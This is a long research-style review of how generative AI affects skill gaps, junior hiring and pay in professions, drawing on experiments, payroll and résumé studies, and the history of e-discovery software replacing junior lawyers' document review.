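Trials inside one occupation miss much of the inequality in the labour market because employers have already selected people with similar education. Cruces and colleagues instead recruited 1,174 people aged 25 to 45 in Argentina between September and November 2025. They counted anyone who had completed more than half of a university or other post-school course as highly educated.

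Every participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. They had to study several sources, work out what had gone wrong and reply with a solution. Some, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant built on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

The highly educated group outscored the less educated group by 0.548 standard deviations without AI and by 0.139 with it, a reduction of about three-quarters. Both groups improved with AI, the less educated by 1.242 standard deviations and the highly educated by 0.834. The remaining gap partly reflects the more detailed instructions that the highly educated group gave the assistant.

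Participants then answered questions about the problem without AI. The less educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than similar people who had not, so they kept part of the gain. But they still scored 0.200 standard deviations lower than the highly educated people who had used it.

This experiment is the best evidence here that AI can help people without much formal education do work that usually goes to graduates. It is weaker evidence that a paralegal could do a lawyer's job, because the exercise took about 21 minutes, supplied all the facts and needed no specialist knowledge. People who relied heavily on the assistant did well even when they put in little effort, so some of the scores reflect GPT-4.1's ability more than the participants'.

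### Trials in which stronger people gained more

Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an adviser built on GPT-4. Revenue and profit did not clearly change on average, but businesses that had been doing well before the trial gained, while those that had been doing badly lost. This trial is particularly relevant to earnings because it measured how the businesses fared, whereas most others use marks or task counts.

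Antonio Roldán-Monés found that AI helped stronger speakers more at a university debating competition. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) reports that Kim and colleagues also found that AI widened the gap between stronger and weaker participants in a trial of investment analysis. These papers date from 2024 and 2025, so the models they tested are also out of date.

The evidence from software development is mixed. According to Cruces and colleagues, a 2026 study by Daniotti and colleagues of more than 160,000 developers found that experienced developers gained most from AI and beginners little. The study used data on developers' ordinary work rather than a randomised trial, so those who adopted AI may have differed in other ways from those who did not. Cui's field experiments found the opposite, but with earlier tools.

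*From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes a small METR trial in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they used early-2025 AI tools on software projects they knew well. This suggests that people who already work efficiently may lose time instructing an AI system and checking its output. The trial included no beginners, so it cannot show whether AI narrowed or widened the gap between weaker and stronger workers.

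Aidan Toner-Rodgers's paper on materials scientists was once widely cited as evidence that AI helps the best researchers most. It is no longer usable because MIT said in 2025 that it had no confidence in the data.

### What the reviews count

*The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025) combined results from 45 studies of AI at work. Of the 26 papers that looked at who benefited most, 16 found that less skilled or less experienced people did. Six found that the answer depended on how they measured the work. The other four found either that high performers gained most or that everyone gained equally.

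Benzell and Myers list ten studies, of which seven found that AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger workers and three found that it widened the gap. This count includes many of the same studies as the other count, so neither independently confirms the other. Both also give a trial with 60 law students the same weight as one with thousands of customer-support staff. One of the seven studies that found narrowing is about taxi drivers.

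Coupé and Wu estimate an average productivity gain of about 17%. They also find signs of publication bias, meaning that researchers are more likely to publish striking results than dull ones. One standard correction reduces the estimate to 7%, but their preferred one leaves it at 17%. The count of who gained most, 16 out of 26, has no such correction, so it may overstate how often AI helps weaker workers most.

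*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of AI coding assistants, finds more agreement about junior developers than about senior ones. Five papers suggest that juniors benefit more. For seniors, two papers report smaller gains, one finds no clear effect, one finds gains only among experienced developers, and one finds lower productivity. AI also tends to help less as tasks become more complex.

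### How better AI can reverse the result

A trial that finds a narrower gap can be right about the AI it tested and wrong about the next version. Benzell and Myers show why with a model in which a job consists of two tasks. In the simplest version,

output = √(skill at task 1 × skill at task 2)

Because the skills are multiplied, being good at one task is worth more to someone who is also good at the other.

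Suppose task 1 is legal research and task 2 is advising the client. A strong lawyer has a skill of 4 at research and 8 at advising, and a weak lawyer has 1 and 2. Then an AI system becomes available that does research at level *A*. Each lawyer uses it only if it is better at research than they are.

| AI's research level | Weak lawyer's output | Strong lawyer's output | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
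| No AI | 1.41 | 5.66 | 4.24 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 5.66 | 3.66 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 5.66 | 2.83 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 4.00 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 5.66 | 11.31 | 5.66 | 2.0 |

Until the AI reaches level 4, only the weak lawyer uses it, and the absolute gap in output shrinks. Above that level both use it, but the strong lawyer, who advises clients better, gains more from the improved research. The absolute gap grows again, and past level 9 it is larger than it was without AI. The ratio of their output falls from 4 to 2 by level 4 and stays there, because the lawyers then differ only in how well they advise. At level 16, the weak lawyer produces as much as the strong lawyer did without AI.

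So far, the strong lawyer has been better at both tasks. If each lawyer is better at a different task, the result depends on which task the AI does. Suppose one lawyer has a skill of 4 in research and 1 in advising, and another has 1 in research and 2 in advising. The first produces 2.00 and the second produces 1.41.

An AI that advises at level 2 helps only the first lawyer, raising that lawyer's output to 2.83 and widening the gap. An AI that does research at level 2 helps only the second lawyer, who catches up with the first. A level 4 research AI raises the second lawyer's output to 2.83, well ahead of the first. A firm that looked only at the size of the gap could miss that the second lawyer had overtaken the first.

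In the population as a whole, people who are good at one kind of mental work tend to be good at others. Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between mathematical and verbal ability in the test scores of 1,618 Americans, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was weaker in legal services, at about 0.3 to 0.5. Benzell and Myers suggest that this positive correlation helps explain why most trials find that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers. The AI in those trials was better than the weakest workers but not better than the best, as in the rows of the table up to level 4.

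Skills may be correlated differently within a single firm. If a firm hires only people who produce about the same amount overall, anyone unusually good at research must be worse at something else, or a better firm would have hired them. In an extreme version of the model, where firms match people perfectly by output, skills within a firm are always negatively correlated. AI could therefore narrow the gap between graduates and non-graduates, as it did in Argentina, and widen the gap between two associates at the same firm.

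### When workers choose how to use AI

Most trials give everyone the same task, but professionals often choose how to spend the time that AI saves. Suppose the two lawyers in the first example hand their research to AI and spend those hours advising clients, which doubles what they achieve in their advisory work. The strong lawyer now benefits from using any AI above level 2, even one that is worse at research than the lawyer.

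The absolute gap then stops shrinking at AI level 2 instead of 4, and returns to its original size at level 4.5 instead of 9. Benzell and Myers keep the time spent on each task fixed, but expect that letting it vary would move the turning points without removing them. A short trial with a fixed task could therefore find that a tool narrows the gap, even if the same tool would widen it when used freely for a year.

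The model also assumes that workers know when AI is better than they are. The law students in 2023 were fairly good at this. Before seeing their grades, they correctly identified the tasks on which GPT-4 had helped them most. The METR developers were much worse, since they had expected AI to make them at least 20% faster. Dell'Acqua's consultants also had trouble. On a task beyond GPT-4's abilities, those who used it were less likely to reach the right answer than those who did not.

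*Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI study materials, suggests that much of the disagreement between studies comes from whether users had to judge the AI's output themselves. AI has narrowed gaps where it supplied expertise that weaker users lacked, or where its output was reliably good. Where it did harm or widened gaps, users had to decide what to accept. The Kenyan business owners, for example, received open-ended advice and chose which of it to follow, and a poor choice could cost them money.

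Freedom to choose cannot be the whole explanation, because the people in Argentina could also accept or ignore what the assistant wrote, and the gap between them still narrowed. Choice probably matters most when the AI's advice varies in quality and the user needs some expertise to tell good from bad.

Skill at using AI could also become a source of inequality. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to teach themselves how language models work. The students studied for at least three hours a day over three days. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except a language model. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on the final test, compared with 48% for the other group.

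The benefit of ChatGPT depended on a student's "AI interaction competence", Anand and Idan's term for skill at giving AI clear instructions, checking its answers and refining them. Beginners gained most if they had this skill and much less if they did not. The benefit did not clearly depend on a student's grades or earlier knowledge.

This result needs confirmation. Twenty students in the group without ChatGPT dropped out before the final test, but only nine in the group with it did, so the students who remained in the two groups may not have been comparable. Anand and Idan also describe their measure of the key skill inconsistently, first as students' ratings of themselves in a survey and later as something inferred from behaviour.

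To test a remedy, the researchers also gave some beginners with ChatGPT a roadmap of which topics to study and in what order. They averaged 45%, compared with 38% for beginners who used ChatGPT without a roadmap, though the evidence for this difference is weak. Their scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of 14 points instead of 22. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. A law firm might similarly narrow the gap between its associates by telling them how to use AI on each kind of document, instead of just giving them a chatbot.

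People who like using AI are not always good at it. In the same study, preferring to learn with AI correlated only weakly with skill at using it (0.26). *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) reports that experienced users of Anthropic's Claude succeed much more often than newcomers, which could add to existing differences in skill. Practice may explain the gap, but people who get good results from Claude are also more likely to keep using it.

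### Trials of AI agents

In May 2026, *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* reviewed the main studies of AI's effect on productivity and noted that they all tested chatbots or code-completion tools, not agents that can carry out a whole task. Models have also become far more capable since those studies. A trial of contract drafting with GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence about an associate who gives an agent the whole deal file.

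The existing trials of agents come from other kinds of work. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment with 647 customer-service workers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba in August 2024. Some of them supervised an AI agent that handled suitable chats while they handled the rest themselves. The comparison lasted only 17 days, because Alibaba then gave the agent to everyone. The job also changed from answering customers to supervising an agent that answers them, and the workers who are best at answering customers may not be the best supervisors.

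In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at skill. They had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses, and compared two AI tools. One was an agent running on GPT-4.1 that edited the students' code directly. The other was a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

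Students who knew more about web programming built better games with the chatbot, but prior knowledge made no clear difference with the agent, because almost everyone scored highly. The gap may have narrowed only because the task was easy, and a harder one might have shown differences between students.

The students then answered questions about their own code. Those who had used the agent understood their code much less well than those who had used the chatbot, and in both groups the students who knew more at the start understood more. If the same happens in a law firm, two associates could use an agent to draft equally good contracts, but only one might be able to tell a partner what a clause is for.

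## Whether better junior performance leads to better jobs and pay

An associate who drafts better contracts with AI may get a raise, or the firm may decide it needs fewer associates. Experiments cannot show which is more likely, because they end before anyone sets next year's pay or hires next year's graduates. Payroll records, online résumés and government registers are better evidence, and they mostly show employers hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI can do. The evidence on pay is more mixed.

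### What experiments leave out

In most trials, everyone does the same task. Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that juniors and seniors in the same profession usually do different ones. A first-year associate drafts memos, while a partner looks after clients and decides strategy. A trial may find that AI helps novices most at drafting memos, but partners do not compete with associates at that task. Juniors also do more of the routine written work that AI does well, so a tool that improves their drafts could make some of their jobs unnecessary.

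Trials measure how AI affects people who already have the work, so they cannot detect an employer's decision to leave a post unfilled. Lichtinger accepts that AI narrows performance gaps on a fixed task, but still considers its effect on inequality an open question.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) sets out a model in which AI helps juniors most and still reduces demand for them. AI takes over some of the juniors' tasks and makes juniors faster at the rest. If a job needs all of these tasks, as a lawsuit needs both research and drafting, both changes reduce the amount of junior time a firm needs. In the model, the only thing that offsets this is that more capable juniors may take over some of the seniors' tasks.

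Suppose a deal takes 100 hours of junior work. AI takes over 40 hours of that work and helps juniors do the other 60 hours' worth in 40 hours, which is 50% faster. A trial of only the remaining tasks would show a large gain for juniors, but the firm would need 60% fewer junior hours per deal. To keep all its juniors busy, it would have to find two and a half times as many deals or give juniors some of the seniors' work.

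Hosseini and Lichtinger found that after 2023, firms that had adopted AI increasingly dropped the tasks AI can do from their job advertisements for juniors, but not from those for seniors. The firms did not measurably add senior tasks to junior jobs.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to track between 3.5m and 5m full-time staff each month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compares how employment in each has changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

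By June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025.

Older workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and even the most exposed group of occupations grew by 4%, so there is no sign of widespread job losses.

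The shortfall comes mainly from reduced hiring, which made a first junior job harder to find. Young people already in exposed jobs were fairly safe, because their chance of leaving or losing those jobs fell at least as much as it did for young people in other jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated automating from complementary use of AI with data from Anthropic on what people ask its Claude models to do. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less where automating use was one standard deviation higher. The difference was about 4 points for people aged 26 to 30 and smaller for older groups. Complementary use was not associated with slower employment growth among young workers, and was associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40.

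This fits the view that AI replaces juniors and helps seniors, but the labels only describe conversations with Claude. They don't measure the effect on a whole team, where a tool that helps a partner may replace an associate.

The 19% figure also covers far more than the professions. Few American lawyers and almost no doctors qualify before 25, so the youngest group includes many more trainee accountants and consultants than lawyers or doctors. Among jobs that people can do from home, Brynjolfsson and colleagues list lawyers as having relatively low AI exposure, while bookkeeping and auditing clerks have relatively high exposure.

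### Other explanations for the decline

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the whole decline. Jobs with high AI exposure differ from other jobs in many ways, including employing more graduates and more often allowing remote work. The table compares employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, after adjusting for some of these differences.

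| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero. Adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. But if something else hurt young graduates' prospects, such as the pandemic's disruption of schools and universities, the smaller, adjusted gap would be the better estimate.

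Young people's jobs in exposed occupations were also on an unusual path before ChatGPT. They did much better than other jobs early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on them by mid-2020. That gain was roughly gone by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and the exposed jobs have since lost another 17 points. A return to normal does not explain that later decline.

The ADP sample may also exaggerate the national decline. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations from 2022 to 2024 was about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP sample over a similar period. The ADP clients in the sample are larger than the average firm, so the sample could miss young people who found work at small new businesses.

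The two sources match much more closely in the industries most relevant here: professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 21 points in the government survey and 23 in the ADP sample. They differ on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs than in others, while ADP shows the reverse. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of this difference. The payroll evidence is therefore more convincing for law, accounting and consulting firms than for hospitals.

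### Employers that adopt AI

Comparing occupations cannot fully separate the effects of AI from those of other shocks to the same occupations. Hosseini and Lichtinger instead compared firms that adopted AI with firms that did not, using the online résumés of about 65m American workers at more than 280,000 firms from 2015 to early 2025.

A firm counted as an adopter once it had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone to build generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up 3.7% of the firms in the sample but had about 16% of the jobs.

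From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at firms that adopted AI as at other firms. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than the trend at other firms implied. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and kept doing so.

A bad year for firms that adopted AI would probably have affected seniors too. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore compared juniors with seniors at the same firm, to remove anything that affected the whole firm. They again found a fall of about 9% in junior jobs. Junior jobs also fell more in occupations where AI can do more of the work.

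Firms that adopted AI cut junior employment mostly by hiring less. Fewer juniors left or lost their jobs than before, and slightly more were promoted, but neither was large enough to offset the drop in hiring. Graduates of mid-ranking universities saw larger declines than those from the most or least prestigious ones.

The decline began in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, when most firms could hardly have rebuilt their work around AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest, but cannot test with their data, that some firms cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. If those firms were too optimistic about AI, they may have to start hiring juniors again.

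*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found a different result in Denmark. It linked a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of jobs, pay and hours. The survey covered 11 occupations with high AI exposure, including accountants, financial advisers and legal professionals.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found that early-career employment declined in exposed occupations, but the decline was no greater at workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI chatbots. Hiring of young people followed the same trend at those workplaces as at others, even where the employer also supplied a chatbot and training.

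The studies may disagree because they count different employers as adopters. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot takes little effort, and most Danish employers in these occupations had a chatbot initiative of some kind. A firm that recruits someone to build AI into its work may be planning much larger changes. Hosseini and Lichtinger's measure misses firms where staff use AI without such a hire, which would tend to make their estimate too small.

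Expectations could also explain the Danish result. If every employer hires fewer juniors because it expects AI to do their work, adopters and non-adopters will show similar declines, even though AI caused them. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such anticipation would push their estimate towards zero. But a weak economy that made all employers cautious would produce the same pattern in their data without any effect from AI.

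Neither comparison measures the total number of jobs lost. Suppose AI adopters hire 100 fewer juniors and other firms hire 80 of the people they turned away. The adopters' junior staff would shrink sharply compared with other firms', but only 20 people would lack a junior job.

### Young workers in other countries

French evidence resembles the American pattern. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for France's central bank, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Fewer people were also leaving or losing jobs. Total employment did not clearly differ between firms that said they used AI intensively and other firms.

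Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that hiring of people aged 21 to 29 has fallen by 75,000 permanent contracts a year. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that junior hiring in office jobs has fallen by 28%, and it links working from home to ease of automation.

Remote work makes it harder to tell whether AI is reducing junior hiring. Firms may hire fewer beginners because supervising them remotely is difficult, and the jobs people can do remotely are often the ones AI can do. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the relationship between AI exposure and junior hiring in the United States became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as payroll data allowed and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the junior share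 of new hires.

Lodefalk (2026) found a smaller decline in Sweden. By the first half of 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 5.5% in the most exposed quarter of occupations, while employment of the oldest workers had risen by 1.3%. Some of the decline seems to come from the interest-rate rises that began in April 2022.

Statistics Canada was more doubtful about AI's role, finding little evidence that it was to blame for the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026). France's Treasury, DG Trésor, considers it too early to measure AI's total effect on employment, partly because few firms have adopted AI.

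### Whether people who use AI earn more

The Danish study is the most direct test of whether working better with AI leads to higher pay. Danes who used chatbots earned more than similar people who neither used them nor were encouraged to by their employer, but they had already earned that much more before ChatGPT existed. The gap was about 9% for users whose employers encouraged chatbot use and about 4% for users whose employers didn't.

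Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users' pay rose no faster than other workers' after November 2022. They could rule out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 2% by the end of 2024. They also found no clear effect in any of the 11 occupations they studied, though those estimates are less precise.

Daily users did no better, and neither did people who said AI saved them over an hour a day or improved the quality of their work. An hour is more than a tenth of a normal working day, so a pay rise proportional to the time saved would have been easy to detect.

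Some workers may overestimate how much AI helps them. Others may benefit through easier or more interesting work instead of higher pay. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks, which helps the employer but may not give workers a reason to ask for higher pay. Fixed pay scales are only part of the explanation, because software developers and marketing staff, who negotiate individually, saw no larger pay gains than teachers, whose pay depends on collective agreements.

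A skill that everyone else can get by opening the same chatbot also gives a worker little bargaining power. An associate who drafts twice as fast with AI can bargain for higher pay only if another employer would offer it, and that employer can buy the same software for its current associates.

AI users changed occupation more often, which is the most encouraging result for Autor's argument that AI opens better jobs to people with less expertise. Those who switched tended to move into better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. But too few switched to raise average earnings for AI users as a whole. The most common moves were into IT support and office work, which, unlike law or medicine, do not require formal credentials.

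### How average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise

Pay in a profession can appear to improve because it employs fewer of its lowest-paid workers. Suppose a small profession has 10 juniors who earn $80,000 each, 10 mid-level staff who earn $160,000 and five seniors who earn $240,000. As the juniors move on, employers replace only one of the 10. Pay at each level stays the same, as does the number of mid-level and senior staff. The nine graduates who would have filled the other junior posts find work elsewhere for $40,000 each.

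| Group | People | Average pay | 90/10 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession before the change | 25 | $144,000 | 3.0 |
| Profession after the change | 16 | $180,000 | 1.5 |
| Profession after the change, plus the nine graduates | 25 | $129,600 | 6.0 |

Average pay in the profession rises by 25% and the 90/10 ratio halves, although nobody gets a raise. If the nine graduates are included, average pay falls by 10% and the ratio doubles. The first two figures are accurate for people still in the profession, but they leave out the people who lost most from the change.

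The two measures need not move together. If employers had hired three juniors instead of one, average pay in the profession would have risen to about $169,000. The ratio would have stayed at 3, because juniors would still have made up more than a tenth of the profession and the 10th percentile would still have been a junior's salary. A falling ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many people the profession hired.

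Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay trends between jobs more and less exposed to AI. Because a lack of new juniors could distort those averages, they also looked at people who stayed with the same employer. These workers' pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, for older workers as well as young ones. Young new hires' starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure.

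Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2025), in *AI Is Already Eroding Wages*, compared starting pay at firms whose staff did little work that AI can do (the least exposed firms) with starting pay at other firms. They found that after ChatGPT's release, starting pay at the more exposed firms fell by 6.3% for juniors and 5.9% for mid-level staff relative to the least exposed. Senior starting pay held steady or rose. If juniors had started on $100,000 and seniors on $200,000, a relative fall of 6.3% for juniors alone would raise the ratio of senior to junior pay from 2 to about 2.1.

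This would support the view that seniors gain while juniors lose, but this evidence is weaker than the payroll data. Azar and colleagues used online profiles and had actual pay for only some positions, so a statistical model predicted the rest, but they found similar wage declines in official data. The exposed firms also began to hire juniors with less education, so part of the fall in pay may reflect a change in who was hired rather than lower pay for the same kind of person.

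A European Central Bank study is closer to the payroll result. According to TheNote's *AI and the US labour market*, it found that between 2019 and 2025 AI widened the gap in US employment growth between occupations at high and low risk of replacement, but not the gap in wages.

Everyone in the Danish survey already worked in one of the 11 occupations when Humlum and Vestergaard chose whom to invite. The finding that AI users earn neither more nor less than before therefore does not cover a graduate who never got a first job in accounting.

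### Pay gaps within one profession

Pay within a profession can become more unequal without changing the average. If AI raised pay by $5,000 for the better-paid half of a group of accountants and cut it by $5,000 for the rest, the average would stay the same, but the gap between the two halves would grow by $10,000. The Danish finding of no average effect does not rule out such changes. Daily users saw no gain, which makes a large hidden benefit for heavy users unlikely, but heavy users are not necessarily the most skilled accountants.

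Meng and Chen measured the spread of pay within US occupations and found no clear link between AI exposure and changes in that spread up to 2023. But their figures include only people with jobs, so a fall in junior hiring could distort them, as in the example above.

Payroll records leave out much of what top earners make. The ADP figures cover base salary but not bonuses, which can be a large part of pay in consulting and at big law firms, and they would not include equity partners' profits. A firm could stop hiring associates and double its partners' profits without any change in the base pay of its remaining staff.

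Data from freelance platforms avoid some of these problems because they include the price of each job and often the worker's earlier ratings. Researchers can use these records to see whether the premium clients pay for a highly rated translator or bookkeeper shrinks once AI is available. But no employer decides whether to train or promote a freelancer, so freelance pay is a poor guide to how AI affects the pay gap between associates and partners.

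Tax records could cover partners' profits as well as salaries. To measure the full effect on a profession, researchers would also need to follow people who trained for it but never entered it, and compare them with earlier graduates. Denmark's registers can follow people from one employer to another, but Humlum and Vestergaard's data end in December 2024, when most professionals who used AI still used chatbots rather than agents that could take over a whole assignment.

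## What electronic discovery did to junior lawyers

No profession has yet had a decade to adjust to generative AI, but lawyers have already been through something similar. Since about 2012 they have increasingly used software to find the relevant documents in large lawsuits, work that big firms used to give to new associates. Associates lost most of this work, but software was not the only cause, because much of it had gone to cheaper lawyers before the software was widely used.

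### Why juniors read documents

During the discovery stage of an American lawsuit, each side must hand over the relevant documents that the other requests. Before doing so, lawyers check each document to decide whether it is relevant and whether they should withhold it as privileged, as they would confidential legal advice. This work is called document review.

Markoff (2011), in the New York Times article *Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software*, described a 1978 case in which five television studios examined six million documents. The work took lawyers and paralegals months and cost more than $2.2m. From the 1990s, email and other electronic files greatly increased the number of documents to review.

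In *Robots Versus Aliens*, a blog post responding to the article, the law professor Michael Dorf doubted that the work had ever justified charging clients several hundred dollars an hour for a young associate. It takes legal knowledge to recognise evidence of an antitrust conspiracy, but very little to see that a document is irrelevant. He suspected that firms used associates because clients would pay the bills. New associates saw document review as something like a "hazing ritual" to endure before partners let them question witnesses or write briefs. It also let a partner profit from thousands of associates' hours on a single case.

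### How the software finds documents

The first tools searched for keywords. A search for "automobile" misses documents that only mention a "vehicle", and a search for "chip" can return documents about computers, paint or chocolate. Technology-assisted review, also called predictive coding, instead learns from lawyers' decisions on a sample of documents.

Suppose a company has one million documents, of which 20,000 are relevant, and a reviewer can read 50 an hour. Reading them all would take 20,000 hours, or about ten people working full time for a year.

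With the software, lawyers who know the case start by reading a sample of 5,000 documents and labelling each one relevant or not, which takes 100 hours. The software looks for words, phrases and groups of related words that distinguish the two kinds. It then scores every other document by how likely it is to be relevant, and ranks them. The lawyers choose a cut-off and read only the documents above it. If they read the top 60,000, the reading takes another 1,200 hours, for a total of 1,300.

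Suppose the lawyers find 16,000 relevant documents this way. Their recall, the share of all relevant documents they found, is 80%. Precision is the share of documents identified as relevant that are actually relevant. If the lawyers handed over all 65,000 documents without reading them, precision would be only about 25%. Reading them removes most of the irrelevant ones, so the software still leaves work for people.

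A lower cut-off raises recall, but each additional relevant document takes more reading to find. Reading the next 60,000 documents would take 1,200 hours and might turn up only 2,000 more relevant ones.

In a real case the lawyers don't know that there are 20,000 relevant documents, so they have to estimate how many they missed. They do this by reading a random sample of the 935,000 documents they set aside, which is called an elusion test. The documents set aside include 4,000 relevant ones, so a sample of 2,400 should contain about ten. By chance it might contain five or 15, which would put the estimated recall at 89% or 73% instead of the true 80%.

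In a later version, called continuous active learning, the software updates its ranking as the lawyers read. They stop when the documents at the top of the list no longer look relevant.

### Accuracy compared with people

Lawyers had generally assumed that having a person read every document was the most reliable method, though expensive. Grossman and Cormack (2011) challenged this in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, using results from a 2009 exercise sponsored by a US government standards institute. Teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the bankrupt energy company Enron for documents that answered mock legal requests. Law students and professional reviewers also read samples, which Grossman and Cormack used to estimate how well people would have done if they had read the whole collection. A senior lawyer settled disputes about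 what was relevant.

| Request | Manual reviewers | Recall, manual | Recall, with software | Precision, manual | Precision, with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | Law students | 76% | 78% | 5% | 91% |
| 202 | Law students | 80% | 67% | 27% | 88% |
| 203 | Professionals | 25% | 87% | 13% | 69% |
| 204 | Professionals | 37% | 76% | 26% | 84% |
| 207 | Professionals | 79% | 76% | 89% | 91% |
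| Average | | 59% | 77% | 32% | 85% |

The teams that used software read an average of 1.9% of the documents, and their precision was clearly better than the manual reviewers'. Their average recall was higher only because the manual reviewers did so badly on two requests, and the overall difference in recall was not statistically significant.

Many of the professionals' mistakes had nothing to do with legal judgment. Grossman and Cormack looked at 211 relevant documents that the professionals had missed and classed 65% of the misses as plain errors. One reviewer working on Request 204, which was about destroying documents, rejected an email whose author planned to be "shredding 'till 11am".

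The comparison favours the software in some ways. Grossman and Cormack studied only two of the 11 teams, which they chose as the most likely to show that software could beat manual review. Cormack had worked on the entry from one of them, the University of Waterloo. ABA Journal's *Still Searching* reports that recall with search technology ranged from 38% to 85% in a later round of the exercise.

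The Waterloo team also had a person read every document it submitted, so its high precision was partly due to human review. In *Humans Against the Machines*, Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020), practitioners who use predictive coding in almost all their cases, complain that enthusiasts have cited the study for things it did not measure. They found that predictive coding missed a substantial portion of the documents that lawyers later used as trial exhibits, but that precision came close to 100% when experts checked the software's selections. Their results support using the software to choose which documents people read, but suggest that it should not decide alone which ones to hand over.

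### The cost of review and the first court approval

Markoff reported that in January 2011 Blackstone Discovery had helped analyse 1.5 million documents for less than $100,000. That is under seven cents each, compared with about 37 cents in the 1978 case, before adjusting for inflation. In the same article, Mike Lynch, whose company Autonomy sold electronic discovery software, estimated that one lawyer would be enough for work that had once needed 500, a figure reproduced in *Lawyers Face Displacement By Computers At Fraction Of Cost* (Recht, 2011). According to History of Information, David Autor told the newspaper that the American economy was being "hollowed out", with new jobs appearing at the bottom.

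A year later, RAND's *Where the Money Goes* (2012) examined what companies spent on producing electronic documents. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, obtained figures for 57 cases from eight very large companies. Review typically made up 73% of the cost, processing 19% and collection 8%. Cutting the cost of review by three-quarters would therefore cut the total by about 55%.

RAND saw little prospect of large savings while people still read every document. Rates for temporary lawyers had probably fallen about as far as they would go. Reviewers were already reading more than 50 documents an hour, and the highest claimed limit was about 100. At that pace, a reviewer has 36 seconds per document, enough for a trained speed reader to skim about 600 words and take in half of them. Reading faster also does little to make reviewers more consistent. In one study that RAND cites, seven teams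 of lawyers with the same training and instructions reviewed the same documents, and the share they marked relevant ranged from 23% to 54%.

Predictive coding looked more promising. One study suggested it could save about 80% of lawyers' review hours, not counting the software supplier's charges. Yet none of the eight companies used it for review. RAND suggested that outside law firms, which received about 70% of the companies' spending on producing documents, might resist losing the income. Lawyers also did not want to be the first to defend the method in court.

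Judge Andrew Peck had already dealt with that second worry by the time RAND published its study in April 2012. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (Peck 2012), he gave what appears to be the first court approval of computer-assisted review. Five women had sued an advertising group for sex discrimination, and the group's public relations subsidiary, MSL, had about three million electronic documents to search. The parties had already agreed that MSL could use the software but disagreed about how, and Peck did not order them to use it.

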